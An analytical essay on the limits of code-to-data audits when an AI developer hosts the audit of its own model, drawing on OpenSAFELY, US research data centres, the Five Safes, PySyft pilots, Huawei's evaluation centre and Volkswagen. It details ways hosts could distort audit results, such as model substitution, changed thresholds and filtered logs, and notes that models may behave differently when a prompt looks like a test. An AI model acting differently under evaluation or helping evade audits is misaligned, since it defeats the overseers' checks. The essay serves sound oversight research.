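# When the Audited AI Developer Hosts the Audit: Limits of the Code-to-Data Model

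## How researchers analyse data they cannot see

Code-to-data research lets analysts study confidential records without receiving copies of them. The analyst writes a program that runs where the data is held, and only checked results come back. The body that holds the data and decides who may analyse it is called the custodian. Statistical offices and health services use this approach for census returns, tax records and patients' notes, which contain so much detail about real people that they are both useful to researchers and risky to share. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to try something similar with outside auditors, who examine a company's model on the company's own machines. The custodian is then also the party under examination, which was rarely the case in the original systems.

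### A study on OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY is a platform for research on patient records held by general practitioners (GPs), or family doctors, in England. A team at the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute built it during the COVID-19 pandemic on behalf of NHS England, which runs the country's health service. It covers the records of more than 99% of the population, as Nab, Schaffer and colleagues report in *OpenSAFELY* (2024). Earlier plans to copy such records into a central database had gone badly, with 3 million people opting out of research use, according to the Bennett Institute (2025). The OpenSAFELY team left the records in place, in the data centres of TPP and EMIS, the two companies that supply GPs' record software.

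A researcher who wants to study patients with high blood pressure first applies for approval. According to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023), the team looks for a track record of good research and solid programming skills. Once she is approved, she writes a dataset definition in ehrQL, a query language that the team made for health records. The definition specifies which patients to include and which facts about them she needs. It usually relies on a codelist, the list of clinical codes that will count as high blood pressure. The software uses the definition to generate dummy data, random records with the same columns as the real ones and no connection to any patient. She writes her analysis in R, Python or Stata and debugs it against the dummy data on her own computer.

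She then uploads the code to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and submits it as a job. The platform runs the code inside the record company's data centre, first extracting the study's dataset and then analysing it. She sees neither the underlying database nor the extracted dataset. She can see the tables, graphs and error logs, but only inside the secure environment, through a viewing tool named Airlock. If she wants a table for a paper, she asks for its release. Before it is released, at least two trained people check by hand that it could not identify anyone. According to OpenSAFELY's documentation, they also confirm that the output fits the approved project.

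A public log lists every job with the requester's name and the time. Researchers may keep their code private while a study is in development, but they must publish it when they share results or within 12 months of its first run on real data, whichever comes first.

The software generates the dummy data without reference to the real records, so the dummy data do not reproduce the relationships between variables, and researchers cannot use them to find out in advance whether a study is feasible. Nab and colleagues concede that debugging can also take longer. But researchers who must write their analysis before seeing any real data, and whose every run is recorded, have less opportunity to try one hypothesis after another until one produces a finding.

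### The American research data centres

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDC) serve a similar purpose using a different method. The 35 centers, mostly at universities and Federal Reserve banks, give researchers access to confidential data from the US Census Bureau and other agencies. The custodian vets each researcher thoroughly, then lets them work with the real records in a controlled room.

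An applicant first contacts the administrator of a centre, who will probably ask for an overview of two or three pages. Under the Census Bureau's *Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), they then discuss whether the project is feasible and likely to benefit the bureau's own programmes. Successful applicants receive Special Sworn Status. If they disclose confidential information, they face the same penalties as the bureau's employees: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The duty of secrecy lasts for life, according to FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026).

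The room has no internet access, and its terminals have no hard drives and connect to Census Bureau servers elsewhere. Researchers may not bring in laptops or USB sticks, or take out handwritten notes. Some projects qualify for remote access, but the work still takes place on the bureau's servers.

The bureau releases results only after a disclosure review, for which researchers should allow at least six weeks. Each estimate must be based on a minimum number of people or households, or of firms and establishments for business data, and some of these thresholds are secret. The bureau will not release results outside the project's approved scope. Until a finding is released, researchers may not discuss it with anyone outside the facility, even to say whether an effect is positive or negative. They must also leave programs and files complete enough for the bureau's staff to reproduce the work.

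The phrase "data they cannot see" describes OpenSAFELY exactly and the American centres only loosely. The difference affects error detection as well as privacy. A researcher who can see the rows can notice that a state is missing or that a variable has impossible values, whereas an OpenSAFELY user has to infer such faults from summary tables and logs.

### The Five Safes

Both systems apply controls that data managers commonly describe with a scheme called the Five Safes. The scheme began in early 2003, when the board of the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) considered a proposal for a virtual research data centre where academics could analyse sensitive records. The proposal had four headings: safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs. Green and Ritchie (2023) report in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* that by 2008 the scheme had a fifth heading,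 safe data, which allowed it to also cover files that the ONS published openly. A New Zealand researcher later gave the scheme its name.

Each heading stands for a question the custodian should answer before giving access. The questions in the table follow Ritchie's *The ‘Five Safes’*.

| Control | Question | Threat | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | Someone uses research access for another end, such as a decision about one person or firm | US law restricts census data to statistical purposes |
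| Safe people | Can the custodian trust the researchers to use the data properly? | A user mishandles records through carelessness or malice | Training, sworn status, criminal penalties |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | Someone copies records or gets in without permission | No internet and no portable drives in the American centres |
| Safe data | Is there a disclosure risk in the data itself? | A record has enough detail to point to one person | OpenSAFELY leaves out doctors' free-text notes |
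| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | A published table gives a person away | Two human checkers on OpenSAFELY |

"Safe" here is a matter of degree, and a custodian can relax one control if it tightens another. An agency might publish a heavily anonymised file on the internet for anyone to download, and keep a nearly complete version of the same file in a locked facility for vetted users. Both arrangements count as safe overall. This flexibility helps explain why the scheme spread so widely. The scheme has also entered UK law through the Digital Economy Act 2017, which created a system for accrediting projects, people, settings and outputs.

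### What the researcher takes on trust

Every threat in the table comes from the user or from a stranger who reads what the user publishes, and none from a custodian who has loaded the wrong file or reported a false number. The Australian Computer Society once proposed an additional heading, "safe organisations", for bodies that have agreed procedures and follow them. Green and Ritchie saw little need for it, since most organisations already cover this under safe people, which concerns the skills, training or assurances that will make *users* behave. They acknowledge that nothing in the scheme guarantees competent planning, training or system design. That is reasonable for a framework about confidentiality, but it leaves the researcher relying on the custodian to hold the right data, run the code as written and return the true result, and she has no way to check any of this under the Five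 Safes.

The data are the hardest of these to check. Nab and colleagues divide the path from a doctor's notes to a published result into three steps. The record company cuts and cleans the raw records to make a research database, the researcher's query turns that database into a study dataset, and her analysis turns the dataset into results. OpenSAFELY publishes every line of code for the last two steps. The first happens inside the company, beyond the researchers' control, and Nab and colleagues suggest keeping it as small as possible. Even honest changes at this stage can change a finding. They cite the REPEAT project, which tried to reproduce 150 published studies of health records. In one case, a change in the source data between versions was a major reason the reproduction had a larger, older and sicker group of patients than the original study. The portion of OpenSAFELY that runs at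 TPP rebuilds its database every week, so researchers may no longer be able to repeat last month's study exactly.

Researchers have somewhat better evidence about the code. The public log identifies what they submitted, and OpenSAFELY keeps old versions of its software environment so that anyone can rerun a program on dummy data. But the platform's own operators keep the log, so it is good evidence that a particular program ran only for outsiders who already trust the operators. Researchers on either system see their results before asking for their release, so they would notice if a different number came out.

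Trusting a statistical agency this much is usually reasonable, mostly for reasons other than the technology. The ONS belongs to the UK Statistics Authority, which reports directly to Parliament rather than through a minister and maintains a code of practice for official statistics. The US Census Bureau is formally less independent of government, since it sits inside the Department of Commerce, but its staff work under the same confidentiality law and criminal penalties as visiting researchers. Those penalties apply to leaks and don't cover wrong answers.

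Other users are a check on wrong answers. By January 2024, researchers from 11 organisations had completed 59 papers using OpenSAFELY, all with open code. The Bennett Institute (2025) points out that each new user can read, evaluate and reuse earlier users' code. If the database had a serious fault, many people studying different questions would encounter it, and some of their results would conflict with one another or with published figures. A custodian who wanted to mislead one user would have to do so without affecting the others' results.

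Perhaps the strongest reason to trust the custodian is that it seldom cares how a study comes out. A statistical office gains nothing if one blood-pressure drug looks better than another, or if small firms are found to hire faster than large ones. The Census Bureau does have a declared interest in accuracy, since it approves projects that may improve its data programmes, so a researcher who finds a flaw in a survey is helping the bureau. It also requires every paper to state that the views are not the bureau's, which gives it little reason to defend or bury any particular finding.

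A public body that holds data about its own performance has a stake in what researchers find. The Bennett Institute's *What is OpenSAFELY* (2020) lists the restoration of NHS services after the first wave of COVID-19 among the platform's research topics. NHS England is one of the platform's funders and its data controller, the body legally responsible for how the data are used. A finding that services had recovered slowly would reflect badly on it. However, private companies hold the records, a university team writes the software and the code is eventually made public, so NHS England could hardly adjust a result alone. American law deals with the problem more directly. The Census Bureau may grant sworn status to a person whom federal law requires to audit, inspect or investigate the bureau itself. That person has a legal mandate, whereas an ordinary researcher, according to FSRDC, has no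 right to be there.

### AI audits and the case for hosting them

In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records and claims so that others can rely on the conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Under its definition, third parties with access to non-public information verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

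Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. An auditor can test part of this claim from outside by sending the model many requests for such help and reading the answers. Other parts need deeper access. The auditor may want the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how it processes inputs, or its activations, which are the numbers it computes in its intermediate layers while processing an input. To find out how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, the auditor needs a version without them. Some questions are about the company, such as whether it investigated past incidents or what its internal risk assessments concluded.

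Developers have good reasons not to send out model weights, training data, internal tools or usage records. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without paying for its training or observing its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues name leaks, theft and sabotage among the dangers of deep access. Training data and internal tools are trade secrets, and an auditor who works for several competing companies could carry knowledge from one to another, even unintentionally. Usage records contain people's private conversations, so privacy law applies. Export controls may also limit which foreign nationals can see certain material. Hospitals have most of the same concerns about sharing their own data.

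The remedies also look familiar. Auditors can work on the company's premises, use devices that the company monitors, or run their tests in a secure environment that the model cannot leave. The host, meaning the party whose machines run the audit, is usually the developer in these arrangements. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have tried software that lets an evaluation run inside protected hardware, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

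Brundage and colleagues say the environment should also prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests. OpenSAFELY has no equivalent requirement, because a health researcher loses nothing when the custodian reads her code, which everyone may eventually read. An auditor's tests are much less useful once the developer has seen them, because the developer can then prepare the model to pass.

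## What changes when the custodian is the party being audited

An auditor sends code c to an AI developer to learn c(M, D), the result of running the code on M, the model that customers use, and D, the full set of relevant records. The developer runs something on its own machines and sends back y, a number or a table.

The developer wants confidentiality, a limit on what y reveals about M and D. The auditor wants integrity, meaning that y = c(M, D). Engineers of code-to-data systems worked mainly on confidentiality and assumed integrity. When a developer hosts an audit of its own model, the auditor faces the reversed trust problem of having to rely on the honesty of the party it is auditing.

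### Why a private answer can be a false one

Confidentiality and correctness do not imply each other. A developer could discard the auditor's code and return zero to everyone who asks. This would reveal nothing about the model or the records, but the answer would be wrong unless the true value happened to be zero. If an auditor submitted code that prints every record, a host who ran it faithfully would return a correct answer and disclose every record in doing so.

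Custodians often change answers on purpose, by rounding them, leaving out small counts or adding random noise. With an agreed release rule, r, the integrity condition becomes y = r(c(M, D)). If the rule adds noise, y should be a fair draw from the distribution that r sets. An auditor who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether a change is agreed protection or tampering.

Confidentiality also makes a false answer harder to spot. If y reveals little about the model and the records, many different models and logs could have produced it. If a host runs the code faithfully on some other log, D′, the result c(M, D′) is still a possible answer as far as the auditor knows. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes a general tension between privacy and verification. For example, someone could cut the date of birth out of her driving licence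 to avoid revealing her address, but no barman would accept the cutting as proof of age.

Statistical offices ask researchers to accept results they can't fully check. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) describes a Census Bureau service for data on income and benefits. The researcher writes her program using synthetic records, which are artificial but resemble the real ones. The bureau then runs the program on the confidential file and releases the output after a strict review. If the output differs from her synthetic result, she can't tell from the difference alone whether the bureau made a mistake, because the synthetic data may have misled her, which is what the service exists to check. She accepts the bureau's result because the bureau has no reason to prefer a different one.

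Trask and colleagues make this assumption explicit in an example about smart electricity meters. Detailed readings could help people save energy, but they can also show when someone is at home and which television channel is on. No party in the example has an incentive to corrupt the data or the calculation, so Trask and colleagues consider verification "likely unnecessary", though they say it may be needed where research groups compete. A company under audit has more at stake than most research groups.

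### The Five Safes in the hands of an interested host

The Five Safes guard against the people who receive data, not against the custodian. *Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton) mentions in passing that data owners can also count as "safe people", but it means owners who listen to their users. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the owner is a national statistics institute, though it describes the framework as relevant to private owners too. If the owner is a developer under audit, each control that protects its secrets also gives it some influence over the verdict.

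**Choosing the auditors.** Like other custodians, a developer has sound reasons to screen people for skill and good faith, since a candidate might work for a competitor or have poor security. But the developer could also prefer a lenient auditor, or stop inviting one who had published a critical report. Custodians often rely on job titles or long publication lists to identify trustworthy users, although Desai and colleagues know of no hard evidence that these criteria work. A rejected auditor would find it hard to show that such a criterion was a pretext.

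Auditors whom a developer accepts may worry about being invited again. Buck of Redwood, a group that reviews some developers' safety work, discussed outside risk assessment in a post on the forum LessWrong. A reader compared the assessors to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about fraud at the energy company Enron because it could not afford to lose the client. Buck agreed that the tension was concerning, though he said Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers.

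Desai and colleagues list "What if the project outputs are critical of the data owner?" among the harder cases under "safe projects" and leave it open. A statistical office deciding which projects to approve may face this problem now and then, but a developer under audit faces it with almost every question worth asking.

Even OpenSAFELY has a version of this problem. According to the Bennett Institute, anyone who wants to use the platform to audit or evaluate a health service needs a senior sponsor from within the health system to vouch that the project is useful. The rule is meant to direct scarce staff time to the projects that most need it. In a company with something to hide, it would let managers veto inquiries into their own work.

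**Preparing the data.** Custodians remove names, take samples and blur details so that nobody can identify the people in the records. Bailie and Gong note that an office assessing the risk of identification should ask whether the data are a sample and how someone selected it. An auditor also needs this information, because the selection determines what she can conclude. A developer that removes every conversation containing personal details protects its users, but it may also remove the cases in which the model had access to somebody's email or bank account and so could do the most damage.

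The developer may also supply finished results instead of raw material. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a version for misuse to estimate the worst that an attacker could do. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that this took a lot of resources, so the company invited outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. This was reasonable, but it meant that the assessors worked largely from evidence that OpenAI had produced.

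A secure facility logs what its users do, which helps detect data theft. When the developer hosts the audit, it can read the same log to learn what the auditor suspects and how she is testing for it. It could then adjust the model and prepare a public reply before she has finished. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without privacy for evaluators, it is hard to fully trust either their independence or their results.

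**Editing the results.** Output checkers can apply fixed rules, such as a minimum of ten people behind every figure, or start from those rules and judge each case. Desai and colleagues recommend judgement for research, since fixed rules block some harmless results and let some risky ones through. Researchers can contest a blocked result, but the checker doesn't have to agree. That discretion works well when the checker cares only about preventing disclosure, but a developer under audit also has a stake in the findings. An auditor might do better with fixed rules, even though they are cruder, because she could at least see when the developer had departed from them.

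When a developer refuses to share data with an auditor, it can usually give a security reason, and the reason may well be true. A table of the requests that got past a model's safeguards would help attackers, but it would also embarrass the company. Companies with good and bad motives would both withhold it, so the auditor can infer little about the company's motives from the refusal alone.

Buck describes the dilemma this creates for anyone scoring a developer. If assessors make their best guess about whatever they cannot see, a company doing worse than expected gains by keeping quiet. If they assume the worst, readers can no longer take the score at face value, and the company can dismiss it as ill-informed. AI Lab Watch, a site that rates developers, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little. Some staff at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings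 less credible.

### Structured transparency

Trask and colleagues use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that control who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they can do with it. A secret ballot is an old example, since it lets everyone learn the result without revealing how each person voted. Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts, which they illustrate with the example of a mailed letter.

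| Component | For a letter | For an audit on the developer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | An envelope | Can the code run without the auditor seeing the model and records, or the developer seeing her tests? |
| Output privacy | Leaving personal details out of the text | Could someone work back from y to the weights or to a user's conversation? |
| Input verification | A signature | Did the code run on M and D? |
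| Output verification | A wax seal | Is y what c produces from those inputs? |
| Flow governance | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows | Who can approve, change or stop the exchange? |

In this framework, the two kinds of privacy make up confidentiality, and the two kinds of verification make up integrity, which the Five Safes leave out. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to AI audits. It describes an "edit problem", in which whoever stores information alters it before passing it on and the recipient cannot tell. A developer could use input verification to prove which version of a model an auditor had tested, and output verification to prove that it had not altered the auditor's code.

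Input verification, as Trask and colleagues define it, lets the recipient confirm that information comes from a source she trusts. In their example of a credit-scoring agency, consumers supply and sign their own data, so the agency can't change a figure without invalidating the signature. An AI developer, however, usually writes, stores and signs the log of its model's behaviour with no outside signatory. The signature then proves only that the developer stands by the file it handed over, not that the file is complete.

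Flow governance also changes meaning. Trask and colleagues worry about what they call recursive oversight, where an overseer needs so much information that somebody must then watch the overseer. They hope technical tools will let small outside bodies check data without seeing it. But if the developer alone decides which checks may run, the outside body has neither the information nor the power to insist on a check.

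### OpenMined's approval workflow

OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, a software library for remote analysis of private data. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* (2023) shows how an outsider could use the library to audit a model's log of responses. The model's owner sets up a server and loads the real log and a mock version, which serves the same purpose as OpenSAFELY's dummy data. The auditor registers, downloads the mock log, writes code that measures how toxic the responses are, and submits the code as a request.

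The owner reads the code and decides whether to allow it. In the tutorial, the owner also runs it on the real log, looks at the result, and accepts the request by depositing that result on the server. The auditor downloads the result and, as intended, learns nothing else about the log. But the owner knew the result before agreeing to release it. An owner who disliked it could reject the request or deposit a different number, and the auditor would have no way to tell.

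OpenMined's tutorial covers the simplest of five planned set-ups, and OpenMined acknowledges that an auditor using it must trust that the files "haven't been faked, swapped, or otherwise tampered with". The more elaborate set-ups would add verification, and OpenMined expects the fifth to make such cheating very difficult. In the table's terms, the simplest set-up gives the owner input and output privacy and control of the flow, but it gives the auditor no input or output verification.

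Dailymotion, a French video platform, used this simple version in a 2023 pilot. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that outside researchers proposed to test whether the platform's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run, and the researchers found no disproportionate amplification. The finding may well be correct, but the company had loaded data that the researchers never saw, and it could have declined the question if it had expected a bad answer. Beers and Toner note that owners could approve or deny every research question in every deployment up to then. They mention that future versions could include checks against deleted logs and switched models.

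Later pilots have mostly improved the auditor's privacy. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, an auditing group, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The tests ran inside protected hardware on Google's cloud and used unreleased prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state that this setup guaranteed that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts.

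Hiding the prompts helps with integrity, because a company can't train its model on questions it has never seen. But hiding the prompts doesn't show whether the weights inside the hardware are the ones that serve customers. That requires other evidence, such as a signed record of what the hardware loaded.

### One question, five distortions

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a developer's agent, a model that can operate a computer for a customer, takes unsafe actions such as deleting files without permission. The developer has a log of 10,000 tasks that customers gave the agent last month. The auditor's code replays each task in an isolated test environment, where a classifier scores the agent's actions for danger. The code counts every task that scores above 0.5 as unsafe and sorts these tasks by type. If it ran on the complete log with the model that customers use, it would find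 200 unsafe tasks, or 2%. The figures are invented, but a reasonable employee of the developer might make any of the changes that follow.

The first change is to the model. The test environment has a safety filter that the customers' version lacks, and nobody thinks to turn it off. The filter blocks half the unsafe actions, so the code would now find 100 cases, or 1%.

The company's lawyers then remove 1,000 tasks from business customers whose contracts forbid sharing their data. These customers give the agent wider powers than other customers do, so their tasks include 60 of the 100 unsafe cases. That leaves 40 unsafe cases in 9,000 tasks, or 0.44%.

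An engineer who reads the auditor's code thinks the classifier is too sensitive. He raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 and doesn't mention it. Only 18 cases, or 0.2%, now count.

Before the result is released to the auditor, an output checker applies a rule from official statistics and removes any category with fewer than ten cases. Of the 18 cases, 12 are deleted files and six are a mix of other kinds, so the auditor receives a table showing only the 12, or 0.13%.

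In her draft report, the auditor says that the business customers' tasks were missing. The developer's contract lets it remove confidential material before publication, and the developer cuts that sentence because it refers to private contracts. Readers take the published rate of 0.13% to cover all customers, although it is one-fifteenth of the figure the auditor set out to measure.

Output verification would have exposed the changed threshold, and reliable evidence about the model would have exposed the filter. The auditor could have accounted for the deleted categories if she had known the rule. If the developer had not mentioned the missing business tasks, she could not have detected them from the returned table and would have needed an independent count of the log. No technical check can stop a company from cutting a sentence when its contract allows it to.

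The public sees even less of the evidence than the auditor does. Buck uses "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an accusation, to describe reports whose conclusions depend on facts they don't state. A reader of such a report trusts the auditor, who may be trusting the developer. Buck also expects companies to report most of the relevant facts in the period of greatest risk, with outsiders producing only a small part.

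None of the five changes required a wish to deceive. Honest mistakes can also make a model look worse than it is, for example if someone loads an old version with faults the company has since fixed. But errors in the two directions probably won't roughly cancel out if the developer sees results before the auditor does, because staff are more likely to look for a mistake behind an alarming number than behind a reassuring one. They would correct the errors that hurt the company and miss many that helped it.

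### What restrains a host

Developers do have a lot to lose by cheating. If a company were caught faking an audit, customers and regulators would have little reason to believe its later claims. False statements to investors or public authorities can also be illegal. Swapping a model or doctoring a log would usually take several employees, any of whom might talk. The reader who raised Enron in reply to Buck pointed out that the fraud eventually brought down both the company and its auditor.

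Reputation and law restrain a host only to the extent that someone is likely to discover a deception, and confidentiality makes discovery less likely. A serious fault in OpenSAFELY would affect dozens of teams, and some of their results would conflict. An AI audit may have only one auditor and one run, with no other result to compare with its own.

Fear of exposure also deters lies more than it deters convenient decisions. A company that left out its business customers can point to their contracts as an innocent explanation, whereas one that invented a number has no such explanation if an employee leaks the real one. In the example, the lawyers, the engineer and the output checker each knew about one small change, and perhaps none of them knew enough to think anything was wrong.

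The everyday penalties also differ. Desai and colleagues know of no statistics institute that has brought a criminal case against a researcher for misusing data. They report that researchers take the loss of access or funding much more seriously than the threat of prosecution. A custodian can impose that kind of penalty on a researcher with little harm to itself. An auditor who objects to a developer's conduct can refuse to sign the report, but she may lose the client and her own access.

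Some of this power could pass to public bodies. Beers and Toner suggest legislation as a fallback for research that companies would rather decline. They cite a proposed American law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. A similar law for AI developers would stop them from choosing the auditor and the question, though they would still prepare the data.

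## How the audited model can differ from the deployed one

Even if a law let an outside body choose the auditor and the question, someone at the developer would still have to load the model. Model substitution occurs when the tested model or configuration differs, intentionally or accidentally, from the one the audit's conclusion is about. A host can cause this without replacing the weights, because customers use the weights in a particular numerical format, with the developer's standing instructions before every conversation and separate programs screening requests and answers. A change to any of these parts can change an audit's result.

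### Eight ways to test the wrong system

| Difference | What the auditor tests | How it could happen by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Other weights | A different model, perhaps a smaller or more cautious one | Someone loads the wrong file |
| Earlier checkpoint | A copy of the weights saved before training finished | The audit has to start before the release is ready |
| Compression (quantization) | Weights stored more precisely than the customers' copy | Engineers compress the model to save money |
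| Further fine-tuning | A version with more or less extra training on chosen examples | A product team adjusts the model's tone |
| Another system prompt | The model with different standing instructions | The test environment has no instructions at all |
| Safeguards on or off | A model with filters that customers lack, or without filters that they have | Nobody checks the default setting |
| A change after the audit | The right system, which customers later stop using | A routine update |
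| Switching while an audit runs | A version that only the auditor receives | Auditors' accounts run on separate machines with their own settings |

Quantization is probably the easiest of these to overlook, since the company may regard both versions as the same product. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at four bits, so the compressed version needs fewer expensive chips. But four bits can represent only 16 values, so rounding changes almost every weight slightly. Audit findings about average answer quality might still hold after this change, but findings about rare failures are less likely to, because small shifts matter most for requests where the model was already close to answering differently.

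Switching models during an audit is the hardest kind of switching to catch with a later audit, because the host can switch again. It is also easier in a code-to-data audit than elsewhere, because the auditor submits her code as a job and the host knows exactly when it is running. To cheat an anonymous tester, a company would first have to work out which requests were hers.

A model can also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, even if the host hasn't swapped in another model. That is a problem for the audit, but it isn't substitution, because the auditor is testing the right system.

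Every row has an innocent explanation, but a developer's motives affect how it responds to checks. A developer that loaded the wrong file by mistake will probably have records showing the error and will fix it when told, while one that meant to cheat can study the check and plan around it.

### Differences that serve the test

Some differences are deliberate, disclosed and useful. For example, the UK AI Security Institute has tested models without the developer's safeguard classifiers, which screen requests and answers.

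In a hypothetical test, an auditor sends 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. With the classifiers off, the model helps with 60. With them on, they block 54 of those 60, leaving six. Both results are correct, but they support different claims. The 60 matters if a thief copies the weights, if attackers learn to evade the classifiers, or if the developer gives selected customers a version without them. The six is what an ordinary customer could get from those requests. A report that gave either number without saying whether the classifiers were on would mislead its readers.

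Even if the host discloses one difference between the audited model and the deployed one, the auditor can't be sure it is the only one. She has to take the host's word that the version without classifiers has the same weights as the deployed model. If the host supplied an earlier, weaker checkpoint, the model might help with only 40 requests, and she would underestimate the danger while believing she had tested the worst case. Similarly, the value of OpenAI's misuse version of gpt-oss as a worst case depends on how hard the company tried to make it dangerous.

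### Huawei's evaluation centre

The closest precedent for an audit inside the audited company comes from telecommunications. Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, supplied equipment for parts of Britain's critical networks, and the British government wanted some assurance that the equipment was safe. In November 2010, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement between Huawei and the government.

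Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget. The staff, about 40 people by the end of the decade, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. An oversight board supervised the centre from 2014. Its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, and its deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), the NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. The centre completed 27 product evaluations in 2017, 39 in 2018, 42 in 2019 and 24 in 2020, when the pandemic limited access to its building.

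Few AI auditors have anything like this access. The centre held Huawei's source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read. A process called a build converts source code into a binary, the file of instructions that network equipment runs. Someone therefore had to show that the code the analysts in Banbury were reading produced the binary that the networks were running.

The board called this binary equivalence. The centre would use the source code and build tools to produce its own binary, then compare it with the version Huawei had released. The board explained in its *Annual Report 2019* that the two had to be equivalent but not necessarily identical, since builds can differ in harmless ways. Finally, the centre would match the result with the software installed in British networks.

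### Why the builds did not match

The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. According to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, it failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought and sending that part to Banbury, so the centre did not have everything that went into the products. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide the full code, and it finished sending replacements a year later. The board noted that every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

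Even with the full source code, the centre could not trust that the builds matched it, because Huawei's build process did not reliably produce the same binary twice. At the request of the NCSC and the centre, the company examined four products from different groups and found the same problem in all of them. After considerable effort, its engineers produced a repeatable build of one, a piece of broadband equipment. This was the only version the centre could trace back to its source, but no British operator could install it because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have.

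The centre's analysts found several causes, which the Oversight Board described in 2019. The virtual machines used for building should have started clean but often contained code left over from earlier builds. Some tools were long out of support, and some gave different results depending on the machine's settings. Components with apparently identical version numbers differed significantly inside. The centre had reported many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time.

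From 2018 to 2020 the board told the government that it could offer only "limited assurance" about the risks from Huawei's equipment, partly because the link between source and binary was missing and partly because the software was poor. Binary equivalence would not have resolved the second problem, because bad source code can be compiled into a matching binary. Similarly, an auditor who confirms that she has the deployed model still has to find out whether it is safe.

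Progress was slow. By the 2020 report, the centre had verified equivalence for eight product builds, which gave the Oversight Board confidence that the centre had inspected those products as installed. But each match still required a special project, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep this up. In its *Annual Report 2021*, the board again counted eight builds, called this in line with expectations, and recorded Huawei's promise to provide equivalence for all officially released network products sold in Britain from December 2020. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, later reported that the government had published no report since then. Outsiders therefore had no board report to help them judge whether Huawei kept its promise.

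### Clean audits of independence

Throughout this period, the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. It found no major concerns. Most of the faults it found were administrative, such as missing signatures on plans and late deliveries of hardware. A less trivial fault occurred in 2019, when three reports on low-impact issues reached Huawei before they reached the NCSC or the operators. The centre changed its software to prevent a repeat.

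These audits were probably right about what they examined, which was budgets, recruitment, planning, reporting and cooperation from the rest of Huawei. They excluded the quality of the technical testing. The board's terms of reference also included whether the centre received code in time to do its work. Even if a company delivers code on time and doesn't interfere, the centre may be unable to show that the company's customers run the same code. An AI developer doesn't solve this problem by promising auditors independence.

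The case does not prove deliberate substitution. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. According to the Oversight Board, the NCSC did suspect that some developers were hiding bad coding practice instead of fixing it, but this suspicion concerned code quality. Huawei gave the centre access and information when asked. After the 2018 report, a spokesman told Computer Weekly that the company was grateful for the feedback and committed to addressing the issues.

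The British government announced restrictions on Huawei in 2020, after American sanctions forced the company to redesign products and the NCSC feared that it could no longer give enough assurance about some of them. The board had no part in the decisions, and its findings alone did not decide Huawei's future in Britain. DCMS, the department responsible for digital policy, cited wider national security concerns in its *Final Huawei Designation Notice* (2022) and concluded that only special measures could manage the risk.

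An AI auditor would have an easier task in one respect. If she has access to the weights, she can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the file with that of the deployed copy. She doesn't need to retrain a large model to see whether the same weights come out, which would cost far too much. She would find it harder to establish which file the company's servers are using and what surrounds it. The centre could at least compare its work with software installed on British operators' equipment, whereas most AI companies keep the deployed model on machines they control.

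### Volkswagen's test mode

The Volkswagen scandal is a clear example of deliberate switching. US law limits the nitrogen oxides a car may emit, and regulators test cars in a laboratory. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected when a car was being tested for emissions and fully turned on its emissions controls only then. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

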